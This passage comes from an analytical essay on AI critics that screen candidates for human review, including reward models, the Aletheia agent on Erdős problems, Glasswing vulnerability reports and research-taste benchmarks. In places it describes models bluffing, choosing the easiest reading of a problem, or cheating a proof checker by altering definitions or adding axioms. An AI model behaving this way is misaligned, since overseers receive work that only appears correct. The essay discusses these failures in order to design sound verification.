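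When good candidates are common, there is much less to gain from screening. *Alternatives to the Validity Coefficient for Reporting the Test-Criterion Relationship* (Allred, 1991) uses hypothetical data for 1,000 people, with a correlation of 0.52 between test and outcome. Without the test, 55% of them succeeded. The strictest cutoff raised this only to 78%.

Allred also constructed two tests with the same correlation, 0.65, and the same share of correct decisions, but opposite weaknesses. Everyone who scored high on the first test succeeded, though many low scorers would have succeeded too. The second test rejected nobody who would have succeeded, but it passed many who failed. A screen like the first would save reviewers the most time and one like the second would protect the good candidates, but a team can't tell from the correlation alone which kind it has.

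### Why people should choose the winner

A critic is least useful among the best candidates. Once the screen has removed everything with a low score, the remaining scores are close together, so they explain less of the remaining differences in quality. If *v* is the variance of the scores among the passed candidates, the correlation there is

*r*√*v* / √(*r*²*v* + 1 − *r*²), where *v* = 1 − *i*(*i* − *z*)

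When the screen passes the top 10%, *v* is 0.17, and a correlation of 0.5 over the whole pool falls to 0.23 among the candidates that pass. In the top 1%, the correlation is 0.18. In Allred's data, the test's correlation fell from 0.52 to 0.39 and then to 0.28 as higher cutoffs removed the weakest scorers.

This can mislead a team that checks its critic only against the candidates people reviewed. A critic with *r* = 0.5 would have a correlation of 0.23 on those candidates, and the team might abandon it even though most of its benefit came from screening out the rest of the pool before review.

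The passed candidates still vary widely in quality. In the top tenth, the standard deviation of the reference judgement is 89% of what it is in the whole pool. Most of the remaining gain therefore requires a reviewer who can judge the candidates better than the critic can. The next table shows the expected quality of a single winner from a pool of 1,000 when *r* = 0.5 and people's reviews match the reference judgement exactly.

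| How the winner is chosen | Human reviews | Standard deviations above the pool average |
|---|---|---|
| Critic's top candidate | 0 | 1.6 |
| People choose from 100 random candidates | 100 | 2.5 |
| People choose from the critic's top 10 | 10 | 2.7 |
| People choose from the critic's top 100 | 100 | 3.1 |
| People choose from all 1,000 | 1,000 | 3.2 |

Reviewing the critic's top 10 candidates produces a better winner than reviewing 100 random ones, and reviewing its top 100 does almost as well as reviewing them all. Letting the critic choose the winner gives a worse result than any of these, so people should choose the winner from the critic's shortlist. Real reviewers also make mistakes, so the gain would be somewhat smaller than the table suggests.

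Models can struggle to tell near-identical candidates apart. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) took work by AI research agents, planted one error in a copy and checked whether language models scored the original higher. The best model succeeded on 45.7% of pairs with errors in reasoning, 54.5% with errors in tool use and 47.5% with errors in the final report. Ties counted as failures, so a model could score below 50% and still do better than guessing, but a critic that ties two candidates doesn't help anyone choose between them.

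### Dividing the budget between critic and people

Plant breeders face a similar problem when they can use a quick early measurement to eliminate some varieties before an expensive field trial. *Improvement by Means of Selection* (Cochran, 1951) works out the gains from selecting in stages like this. With a critic, the cheap stage is generating and scoring candidates, and the expensive stage is human review. Money can go toward enlarging the pool of candidates or lengthening the shortlist that people review.

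Suppose the whole budget equals 100 human reviews, generating and scoring a candidate uses a hundredth as much of it as one review, and *r* is again 0.5.

| Budget spent on generating and scoring | Pool | Shortlist | Expected quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 99 | 2.50 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 90 | 3.10 |
| 30% | 3,000 | 70 | 3.28 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 50 | 3.31 |
| 80% | 8,000 | 20 | 3.19 |
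| 90% | 9,000 | 10 | 3.02 |

Splitting the budget evenly between the two stages is about the best, but spending anywhere from 30% to 60% on generating and scoring gives nearly the same result. Both stages have diminishing returns, so results suffer most when either one gets too little money. At these prices, the best share for generating and scoring rises with the quality of the critic, from about 30% when *r* = 0.3 to about 70% when *r* = 0.7.

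These figures hold only if people catch what the critic misses. Rao and Callison-Burch found that a more expensive model used instead of people may make many of the same mistakes as the critic.

### Whether benchmark scores predict good selection

Teams often choose a reward model by its benchmark accuracy, which is how often it prefers the better answer to a question. In one such benchmark, *RewardBench 2*, a model must find the one correct answer among four. In the paper of the same name, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested whether scores on the benchmark predict how well a model picks the best of many answers. They generated 16 answers to each question in seven other test sets and had 113 reward models choose among them. The scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the models' choices. They were a much poorer guide to which of 17 reward models would work best for training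 a generator.

However, the 113 models ranged from poor to excellent, and a correlation shrinks when the range narrows. If the normal model also holds for reward models, the correlation of 0.87 across all 113 falls to about 0.59 among the top tenth. A benchmark is therefore more useful for ruling out bad critics than for choosing between good ones.

In theory, a reward model that ranks every pair of outputs correctly is optimal for picking the best of many, as *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves. Real models make errors, and some errors matter more than others. Gui and colleagues point out that when a model picks the best of 64 answers, its choice comes from the top 1% of its score distribution about half the time. Benchmarks, however, average over the whole range. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that errors among the highest-scoring outputs cause most of the harm when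 a reward model is used for training. Picking the best of many usually involves milder selection than training does, and *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that accuracy on middling answers can be more informative in that setting.

Testing the top of the score range separately hasn't yet proved much better than testing overall accuracy. Gui and colleagues measured how good the top-scoring answers were in 65 combinations of task and reward model. This measure and ordinary ranking accuracy predicted about equally well where picking from fewer answers would help. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) write in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* that accuracy on pairs determines whether picking from two answers beats taking one, while the highest scores determine the result of picking from very many.

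A more common problem is that a critic is tested on a different task from the one it will be used for. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Choosing the top-scoring answer to each prompt achieved 21% of the possible gain over random choice. Much of the overall agreement came from predicting which prompts tended to get good answers, which doesn't help in choosing among answers to one prompt.

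Landesberg repeated the test with five models on 500 of the prompts.

| Model | Correlation over all answers | Correlation within a prompt | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

The selection formula predicts that the last two columns match, and they differ by at most about 6 percentage points. So the formula works reasonably well for real critics and mild selection, provided *r* comes from the same kind of pool the critic will screen.

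Landesberg also added deliberately bad answers to the original test, which raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and the share of the possible gain from 21% to 67%, although the model was no better at telling similar answers apart. A critic can score well on such a pool by rejecting the obviously bad answers. That helps reviewers, but it is little evidence that the critic can pick the best of the rest.

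Ties were another reason for the weak results. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so two answers to the same prompt tied about two thirds of the time. When it compared two answers directly instead of scoring each one, its share of the possible gain rose from 21% to 61%. In a stricter test with four answers, however, comparing every pair did worse than scoring.

When the pool contains answers to many prompts, it helps to know which prompts attract good answers. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, had six reward models select the top 30% of such a pool. People had rated the answers for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The selected answers averaged 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for random selection and 3.73 for perfect selection, so the models achieved 41% to 56% of the possible gain over random selection. Most of the shortfall came from taking too many answers to some prompts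 and too few to others, and much less came from misranking answers to the same prompt.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski then trained otherwise identical reward models with and without information about the average rating for each prompt. The models without it were slightly better at ranking answers to the same prompt (76.1% against 75.3% for the larger size), but the answers they selected from the whole pool were rated 0.12 points lower. They would therefore have scored higher on a benchmark that compares only answers to the same prompt, despite being worse at selecting from the pool. In a separate comparison of nine existing models, the one with the highest score on the original RewardBench was also not the best at selecting answers.

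### The full cost account

In the running example, the screen avoids 886 reviews and cuts the number per good find from 50 to about 7, but it has costs of its own:

net saving = reviews avoided − critic compute − training labels − value of good candidates lost

The savings are easier to calculate if all work is measured in human reviews. Suppose the critic needed 500 training labels, each label takes as long as a review, and scoring a candidate counts as a thousandth of a review.

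| | One pool | Ten pools |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews avoided | 886 | 8,860 |
| Critic compute | −1 | −10 |
| Training labels | −500 | −500 |
| Saving before counting lost candidates | 385 | 8,350 |
| Good candidates lost | 4 | 40 |
| Cost per good find, in reviews | 38 | 10 |

If the team uses the critic for only one pool, labeling offsets over half of the 886 reviews it saved. People reading at random would find 16 good candidates after about 800 reviews and could stop there, so compared with them, the screen saves only 186 reviews once the labels are counted. Over ten pools, labeling offsets only a small share of the savings. West and colleagues' critic needed 10,000 labels and screened 6.5 million statements from GPT-3, or 650 per label.

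Labelling candidates from the pool itself wastes less work, because the people labelling will find some of the good ones. A random 500 would contain about 10 of the 20 good candidates. If the critic then screened the other 500 as accurately as before, it would pass 57, of which 8 would be good. Counting the labelling, people would find 18 good candidates in 557 reviews, or one for every 31 reviews. But 10 good examples are very few to learn from, and a critic trained on them may not reach a recall of 80%.

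Compute is usually the smallest cost, but the most extreme case in Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison is a prompted critic 357 times as expensive. That critic would cost the equivalent of 357 reviews per pool, or 40% of the reviews avoided.

Leaving aside labels and compute, the screen saves 886 reviews and loses 4 good candidates, or one for every 222 reviews saved. If a good candidate is worth more than 222 reviews, reading the whole pool is better, provided there are enough people to do it. If a good candidate is worth between about 7 and 50 reviews, reading the whole pool isn't worth the effort but screening is, so the screen makes it worthwhile to look for candidates that nobody would otherwise have looked for.

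### When a screen does not pay

The critic in the running example needs 500 labels, so it has to screen at least 564 candidates before it saves any reviews overall. Training a critic for a small, one-off pool therefore makes little sense, though a prompted critic that needs only a few labels for checking might still be worth using.

Training a screen also makes little sense for someone who needs only one good candidate from one pool. A reviewer would find one after about 50 reviews when reading at random, or about 7 with the screen. The screen saves at most about 43 reviews, so training it would reduce the total work only if it took fewer than 43 labels.

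A screen saves little work when the base rate of good candidates is high. If half the pool is good, people already find a good candidate every two reviews on average, and a perfect critic could only halve their work. When good candidates are rare, a screen can save a lot of work and still not be worth running. If 1 candidate in 1,000 is good, an imperfect critic might cut the reviews per good find from 1,000 to about 126, but that is still too many if a good candidate is worth only 100 reviews.

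## Screening for correctness: proofs and software flaws

Experts can take a long time to determine whether a proof is valid or a reported software flaw exists, so a proxy critic is clearly useful here. Both questions have definite answers that people can eventually establish, which makes the critic's errors easier to count than in matters of taste.

### Seven hundred open problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of unsolved problems, which fellow mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran an AI agent called Aletheia on all 700 problems then listed there as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) tracks Aletheia's answers through to the final human judgment.

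*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with three parts, all running on Google's Gemini model. A generator writes a solution in ordinary mathematical prose, a verifier looks for flaws, and a reviser tries to repair them. The cycle repeats until the verifier approves a solution or the agent reaches a preset limit on attempts. The verifier is the proxy critic, but it does more than screen solutions because the flaws it finds also shape the next draft.

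A separate verifier helps because the model can spot flaws in a finished solution that it overlooked while writing it. The researchers aren't sure why. Training may have encouraged the model to bluff, or a long chain of reasoning may make a wrong conclusion look well supported.

| Stage | Who or what judged | Answers left |
|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | | 700 |
| AI verification | Aletheia's verifier | 212 |
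| Quick review | Mathematicians, mostly from other fields | 27 |
| Full review | Specialists, with help from outside experts | 13 |

The few specialists could not read all 212 answers carefully, so the mathematicians in the quick review accepted that they would make some mistakes. Twelve answers were too ambiguous to grade, for example because the question was open-ended. Of the other 200, 137 (68.5%) were fundamentally flawed and 63 (31.5%) were technically correct. Only 13 of the 200 (6.5%) were what Feng and colleagues call meaningfully correct, that is, they also answered the question Erdős intended.

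People had to review about 16 verifier-approved answers for each one that survived their review. The verifier passed 30% of the pool, so good answers were at most 3.3 times as common among the approved answers as in the full pool. That is a modest gain, but the small team could not have evaluated answers to all 700 problems.

Aletheia looks much more reliable on benchmarks. It returned solutions to 29 of 30 olympiad-style problems, and these earned 96% of the marks. It answered fewer than 60% of the questions in a set of PhD-level exercises, and more than 82% of those answers were correct. Those tests used a stronger version of Gemini, which explains some of the difference. The pool of candidates probably explains much of the rest, since correct solutions are far more common for exercises than for open problems.

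Even for proofs, the reference judgement is not always clear. Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's first solution to problem 1051, which turned out to be its most interesting result. Four accepted it, but the fifth rejected it because an important step cited "standard comparison theorems" without details. The graders still disagreed after discussing it.

Feng and colleagues report no grading for the 488 problems that had no approved answer, so we don't know how many good answers the verifier rejected. If Aletheia had written a good answer to just 2% of those problems, the verifier would have rejected about 10 good answers, and its recall would have been 57%. Grading a sample of the rejected answers would have given an estimate of recall.

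Some indirect evidence suggests that the whole process missed solvable problems. The study lists six other problems that AI systems elsewhere solved soon after Aletheia's run, and these were presumably among the 700. But Aletheia may never have written a correct solution to any of them, in which case the verifier did not reject any correct solutions to these problems.

### Correct answers to the wrong question

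The verifier's approval meant that an answer looked correct, not that it addressed the problem Erdős intended. Of the 63 technically correct answers, 50 were based on a different reading of the problem, and many of those readings made it trivial. Nobody had given Aletheia the definitions that Bloom's site uses, and some of the technical terms have more than one valid meaning.

Feng and colleagues' paper on Aletheia adds that the agent tends to choose whichever reading of a problem is easiest to answer, even when a human expert would see at once that nobody intended it. A verifier that runs on the same model may well accept the same reading. If so, checking the proof more thoroughly would not help, because the mistake is in how the agent read the problem.

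Sometimes the problem was misstated. For problem 75, Aletheia correctly answered a nontrivial question that Bloom's site had copied accurately from a paper by Erdős. The team learned only after consulting outside experts that Erdős had misstated the problem in that paper, though he had stated it correctly in two others.

The experts spent less time and effort checking the proofs than establishing whether each answer addressed the intended problem and whether someone had already published a solution. Aletheia had found five of the 13 solutions in existing papers and worked out four more that people later discovered in the literature. One of these four followed from a passing remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seem not to have noticed that they had solved an Erdős problem. Another problem was nearly identical to a question from a 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team.

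That left four answers that appeared to be new, two of which solved only part of a problem. The count was once nine but fell as people found earlier work. The team had reviewed 53 approved answers for each new result, and its experts judged that none was enough for a research paper by itself.

The rediscovered solutions also raised a question of credit. The researchers read Aletheia's logs and saw no sign that it had copied the published versions, but the underlying model could have learned them during training. A critic that judges only a proof's validity would pass such a solution without warning.

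### Proofs that a computer can check

Aletheia's approvals soon became more reliable. In February 2026, DeepMind ran two versions of it on First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose solutions mathematicians had found but not yet published. Both versions answered the same six problems and returned nothing for the other four. Most of the experts grading each answer judged it correct in 9 of the 12 cases. In one of the three failures, Aletheia had again misread the question. The improvement came partly from newer models and partly from a better pool of problems, each of which came from a mathematician's own research and was known to have a fairly short solution.

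By the summer, AI systems were solving famous problems. In May, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. In July, Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra, which he had found with help from Claude Fable 5. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) contrasts the unit distance result with the many obscure Erdős problems that AI had solved by slightly changing familiar techniques. It should also be easier to check whether a famous problem has already been solved, because specialists have followed it for decades and would probably know of a solution.

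A proof checker such as Lean can remove the need for a correctness screen. *FrontierMath Erdős* is a benchmark of 68 open conjectures that models must prove or disprove in Lean, so nobody has to read the failed attempts. GPT-6 Astra resolved 3% of them with a budget of $300 per problem, and the other four models resolved none.

The checker has to be hard to cheat, because a model could otherwise prove an easier statement, change a definition, or add an axiom that assumes the result. The benchmark's checker compares the statement and every definition it depends on with a trusted copy, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and rechecks the whole proof from scratch in a separate environment.

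With such a checker, people do their work before the models start. Bloom chose the problems and reviewed machine-written formal statements for 18 of them. Volunteers and researchers had already written statements for the other 50. This takes the same effort whether the models make one attempt or a million, but human grading takes more effort as the number of answers grows. In the second round of First Proof, 30 referees graded 39 AI solutions, with two or three people reading each one, and the answers from every new system that enters will need to be graded the same way.

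Even when a proof is correct, people can be unsure what it settles. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which an AI agent attempted 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine. The nine statements came from seven problems, and the proofs settled only four of those problems unambiguously. One of the other problems concerned the "density" of a set of numbers, which has several definitions. The agent disproved the conjecture under one definition and proved it under another, and a third version is still open.

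According to *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a checked proof shows that a particular formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that the statement captures the intended problem or that the result is new. A critic may help check whether the statement captures the problem. The paper mentions FormalAlign, a model that scores how well a formal statement matches the original wording. It could reduce the number of statements people have to review, although a high score doesn't prove that the statement and the wording mean the same thing.

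Checkers also reject good mathematics. A model may find a correct argument and fail to express it in Lean, often because the argument relies on published results that nobody has yet added to Lean's library. Some questions need concepts that the library does not yet define. In those cases people still need to judge proofs written in ordinary prose, and a verifier like Aletheia's can save them time.

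### Checking AI reports of software flaws

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, an effort to find and fix security flaws in important software using its model Claude Mythos Preview. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) introduced the model the same day.

Models first rate each file in a program from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain a flaw, and separate agents then examine different files. An agent reads the code, identifies a possible flaw and runs the program to test it. If the flaw seems real, the agent writes a report with steps for reproducing it, and a final agent checks the report. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic's commercial product Claude Code Security also verifies every finding in several stages.

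Anthropic's public dashboard of flaws in open-source software describes the human review that comes next (Anthropic, 2026). Six outside security firms try to reproduce the flaws, decide whether they are real and rate their severity. They then write reports for the software's maintainers, who have to fix the flaws.

The firms have usually agreed that the flaws were real. In May, Anthropic reported results for 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical severity. Reviewers confirmed 90.6% as real flaws, but only 62.4% as high or critical. By November 2, the firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009 (94.2%).

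Only 31.5% of the answers that Aletheia's verifier approved were even technically correct. Agents that look for software flaws likely do better partly because they can run the program. If a report shows how to make a program crash, anyone can try it, whereas Aletheia's verifier had only a written argument to assess.

According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), however, the 94.2% figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for instance because normal use never reaches the faulty code. As with the Erdős problems, a finding can be correct without being new or relevant. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, points to questions that maintainers can answer, such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw, whether the project already knows about it, and whether it falls outside what the project tries to protect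 against.

The firms also prioritize the findings that look most serious, so their results may not apply to the 31,590 candidates they have yet to review.

### More reports than people can fix

The dashboard showed these totals on November 2, 2026:

| | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
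| Reported to maintainers without independent review | 3,225 |
| Patched | 629 |

Reviewers are falling further behind the models. On October 8, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported more than 29,000 candidates and about 6,000 reviews, and described the company as "bottlenecked" on human validation. Less than a month later, the dashboard showed almost 9,000 more candidates but only a few hundred more reviews. At that pace, reviewing the existing candidates would take years, even if the models found no more.

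Reporting is a bottleneck as well as review. The firms had confirmed more than 4,000 findings that had not gone to maintainers as reviewed reports. Some of these were probably duplicates, but Anthropic says it also lacks the capacity to report everything it has confirmed.

Maintainers then have to write the patches. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows that as of May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 projects and maintainers had patched 97. By November, they had patched 629 of 5,087. The share of flaws patched had doubled to 12%, but the number still unpatched had tripled, from about 1,500 to almost 4,500.

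Anthropic also keeps a ledger with an entry for each finding it has reported or plans to report. In *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Poireault (2026) writes that the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 fixed findings and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. Another 193 were awaiting disclosure, 1,654 were duplicates, and Anthropic had withdrawn 419. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that the ledger gained 4,613 entries but only 15 fixes between early September and early November.

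The figure of 217 is probably too low. The dashboard lists 629 patches, and VulnCheck itself traced 442 published vulnerability records to Anthropic. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's criticism with the dashboard and found the criticism only partly justified. Cornelißen adds that neither source shows the flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. Still, both the ledger and the dashboard show that maintainers had not yet fixed the great majority of the open-source flaws reported to them.

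The ledger defines a duplicate as a finding that Anthropic later recognised as the same bug as another of its own findings. The models had therefore reported many bugs more than once, and a better check could have caught some of these repeats before anyone outside the company saw the reports. VulnCheck attributes the rise in duplicates to delay, arguing that other people find and fix the same flaws while reports wait, but this doesn't match the ledger's definition.

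Maintainers had struggled with AI-generated reports long before Glasswing. Anthropic acknowledges that maintainers used to receive "mostly slop" from language models, and says that they now receive high-quality reports. The number of reports has also grown. According to the Atlantic Council, the lead developer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, said that its rate of security reports had doubled in a year. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down to give them time to design patches.

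Under Anthropic's disclosure policy, a human researcher generally reviews and confirms findings before the company reports them. In October, however, it launched OSS Scanner, a service that lets maintainers request a scan and sort through the results themselves. It also said that it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked to receive everything. Skipping human screening may suit a project with time to spare, but its maintainers then have to do the work that the security firms would otherwise have done.

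The curl project shows how much work that can be. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 in VulnCheck's count, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were low-severity vulnerabilities, and nine were still awaiting a verdict. So at most 15 of the 34 (44%) can be vulnerabilities, whereas the firms confirmed 94.2% across all projects. One project is a small sample, and the standards also differ. The firms count a real bug as valid even if it lies outside the project's security concerns, while a maintainer may reasonably say that it isn't a vulnerability.

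A critic that better predicted whether a flaw is real would save the security firms little work. Because 94% of the findings they review are valid, even a perfect critic would spare them only 6% of their reviews. A critic that predicted which flaws maintainers would prioritize would help both the firms and the maintainers more. Developers would need maintainers' verdicts to train it, and those come slowly because maintainers already have thousands of reports waiting.

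## Screening for quality where experts disagree

A critic that screens research ideas for promise or chess puzzles for beauty has to predict the opinions of people who often disagree with each other. There is no fact about either quality comparable to whether a proof is valid, which has a definite answer even if it takes a long time to find.

### Ranking research ideas

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto had a language model write 4,000 short ideas on each of seven topics in natural language processing. Only about 200 per topic remained after they removed near-duplicates. To choose a model for ranking the remaining ideas, they tested several on pairs of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, one accepted and one rejected. Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified the accepted paper 71.4% of the time. They then used it to compare the generated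 ideas two at a time in a tournament.

Seventy-nine researchers scored the resulting proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing who or what had written them. Each row of the table covers 49 proposals.

| Proposals | Novelty | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Written by researchers | 4.84 | 4.68 |
| AI-written, chosen by the ranker | 5.64 | 4.85 |
| AI-written, chosen by a person | 5.81 | 5.34 |

One of the paper's authors chose 49 ideas from the same generated pool as the ranker. Only 17 matched the ranker's choices, and the author's set scored half a point higher overall. The study had no randomly chosen set, so it can't show how much better the ranker was than chance.

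The ranker's accuracy on conference papers was a poor predictor of its accuracy on ideas. On the proposals, it agreed with the reviewers only 53.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The reviewers agreed with each other only slightly more often, at 56.1%. Judging a proposal means guessing how the work will turn out, without the results and finished argument that a paper provides.

The first reviewers' guesses were often wrong. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), the same team of three recruited 43 other researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas. Each spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, which experts reviewed blind. Scores fell significantly more for the AI-written ideas than for the human ones on every measure, so the AI ideas lost their lead and the human ideas moved ahead on several measures. Even a critic that predicted the first reviewers'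 scores perfectly would therefore have favoured ideas that looked better than they turned out to be.

### A benchmark for research taste

Models in 2026 are far more capable than those of two years earlier, but they still struggle to predict which ideas experts will like. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts' labels on 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers.

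Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged them. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart, and used that researcher's preference as the label. Scores from researchers outside that discussion agreed with the label 77% of the time.

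The benchmark has only 92 pairs, and the models' results look a lot like chance. Random guessers would average 50%, with a standard deviation of 5.2 percentage points. The 19 models averaged 52%, with a standard deviation of 5.1 points. The best of 19 random guessers would score almost 60% on average. The comparison is rough because the models' errors are correlated and many pairs share a proposal.

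Some signs suggest that Fable 5's result is more than luck. Its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning effort, and it scored 62% after the researchers removed the four most frequent proposals. But small changes to the test moved scores a lot. For example, Opus 5 scored 51% when asked to predict a particular researcher's preference and 62% when asked for its own.

Among the 19 models, newer ones did not clearly do better. Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, scored 56%, while the three GPT-5.6 models, released in July 2026, each scored 48%.

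One reader of the *TASTE* announcement on LessWrong objected that the researchers and Fable 5 both had too few resources. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and Fable 5 used few tokens and could not search the web. More time might well improve both scores. But a screen is meant to save time, so a critic that needed hours per proposal would be much less useful.

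### Why stronger models need not be better critics

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. The two models lead Epoch's index of general capabilities, but neither met the standard Epoch sets for its own employees. The index mostly reflects tasks with checkable answers. Predicting a researcher's preference also requires knowing what that researcher values, and a model can get better at mathematics without learning that.

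Models do much better when experiments can correct them. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems. The model designed experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model used the results to decide what to try next. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing power as the best human attempt to reach the same score, though the margin is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37 times the human efficiency. In TASTE, by contrast, a model judges an idea before anyone has tried it, as a critic screening proposals does.

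A model's skill at judging how well a text answers a question can make it a worse critic. The researchers and the models were both instructed to judge each proposal on its merits, regardless of how closely it answered the question that prompted it, but the models tended to reward close answers anyway. When both proposals in a pair answered the same question, 42% of the models' explanations relied mainly on how well each one answered it. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on only 31% of these pairs, compared with 69% of pairs from different questions. Hiding the question raised its agreement on same-question pairs to 47%.

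There were only 18 same-question pairs, so these figures are imprecise. They matter because a team usually generates many ideas for one question and wants to find the best. Fable 5's overall score comes mostly from comparing ideas for different questions.

The models also seem able to judge some qualities that researchers value without giving them the same weight in their overall preferences. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more novel and which was more important. The novelty ratings correlated with the researchers' preferences at 0.36 to 0.51, but hardly at all with the models' own preferences. The importance ratings closely followed the models' own preferences and only weakly predicted the researchers'. Cao and colleagues found the same pattern in chatbot answers, where reweighting a model's judgements of separate attributes brought its overall judgement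 closer to the reference labels. Ranking proposals by the models' novelty ratings alone might therefore match researchers' preferences better than asking the models for an overall verdict, but this would need testing on new pairs.

Giving the models examples of the researchers' past judgements raised Kimi K3's score from 59% to 66% but lowered Opus 5's from 51% to 41%. Many of the models' explanations relied on crude rules about individual researchers, such as which techniques they liked.

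### What a 60% critic is worth

Under the normal model used earlier for selection gains, a critic's accuracy on random pairs depends on its correlation *r* with the reference judgement:

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

An accuracy of 60% gives *r* = 0.31. But the pairs in TASTE were not random. The labelling researcher scored the two proposals at least two points apart, or about 2.1 standard deviations of all the scores. If *d* is that gap in standard deviations, then

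accuracy = *Φ*(*rd* / √(2(1 − *r*²)))

where *Φ* is the cumulative normal distribution. Getting 60% of such clear-cut pairs right requires an *r* of only about 0.17. The table applies these figures to the running example, in which 20 of 1,000 candidates are good and people review 114.

| Critic | *r* | Good candidates passed, of 20 | Reviews per good find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0 | 2 | 50 |
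| 60% on clear-cut pairs | 0.17 | 4 | 27 |
| 60% on random pairs | 0.31 | 6 | 18 |
| 77% on clear-cut pairs | 0.44 | 9 | 13 |

Even on the less favourable reading, the critic nearly halves the work needed to find a good idea, but it also rejects 16 of the 20 good ones. That may be acceptable to a team that can generate ideas easily and needs only a few. The critic would be a poor way to decide which of a hundred applicants gets a grant. The data also don't rule out a true accuracy of 50%, in which case the critic would save no work.

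The last row describes a human researcher and shows how hard the task is. By this estimate, a researcher choosing 114 proposals for a colleague to read would miss more than half of those the colleague would like.

A critic might do better on unscreened ideas than on TASTE, because TASTE's proposals had already been through several rounds of selection. Opus 4.6 wrote 80 proposals for each question, and an automated grader reduced them to 20. An AI agent, with some human feedback, then chose three for quality and variety. Removing the weakest proposals leaves smaller differences for a critic to detect. The agent estimated quality by each proposal's similarity to proposals by human researchers. Baig and colleagues thought this improved the proposals but made them less novel, which is a drawback because novelty closely tracked the researchers' preferences.

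A separate comparison showed no measurable benefit from the whole process. About half the time, researchers preferred the proposals it produced to those Opus 4.6 produced without it. The researchers also agreed with each other only about half the time, so the comparison could have missed a real improvement.

People can find this screening just as hard. In December 2025, the team generated 40 proposals with an earlier system, chose two themselves and entered them in a real selection round without revealing that AI had written them. One came 37th out of 74 and the other last.

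### Many criticisms, poor shortlists

Scientific peer review has the same difficulty, but it is easier to measure there. In *More Than Mimicking Reviewers* (Parsa and Rezaei, 2026), the candidates are criticisms of a manuscript, generated before submission so its authors can still act on them. Parsa and Rezaei compared these criticisms with the concerns human reviewers later raised about the same manuscripts at ICLR 2026.

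The main difficulty in generating enough criticisms was avoiding repetition. The reviewers of ten papers had raised 178 distinct concerns. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote 512 criticisms of each paper in independent batches and covered 45% of those concerns, but only 13% of its criticisms were distinct. The researchers then had the system reject repeats and list the points already made. This raised coverage to 79%, or 85% with serious concerns weighted more heavily, but used five times as many tokens.

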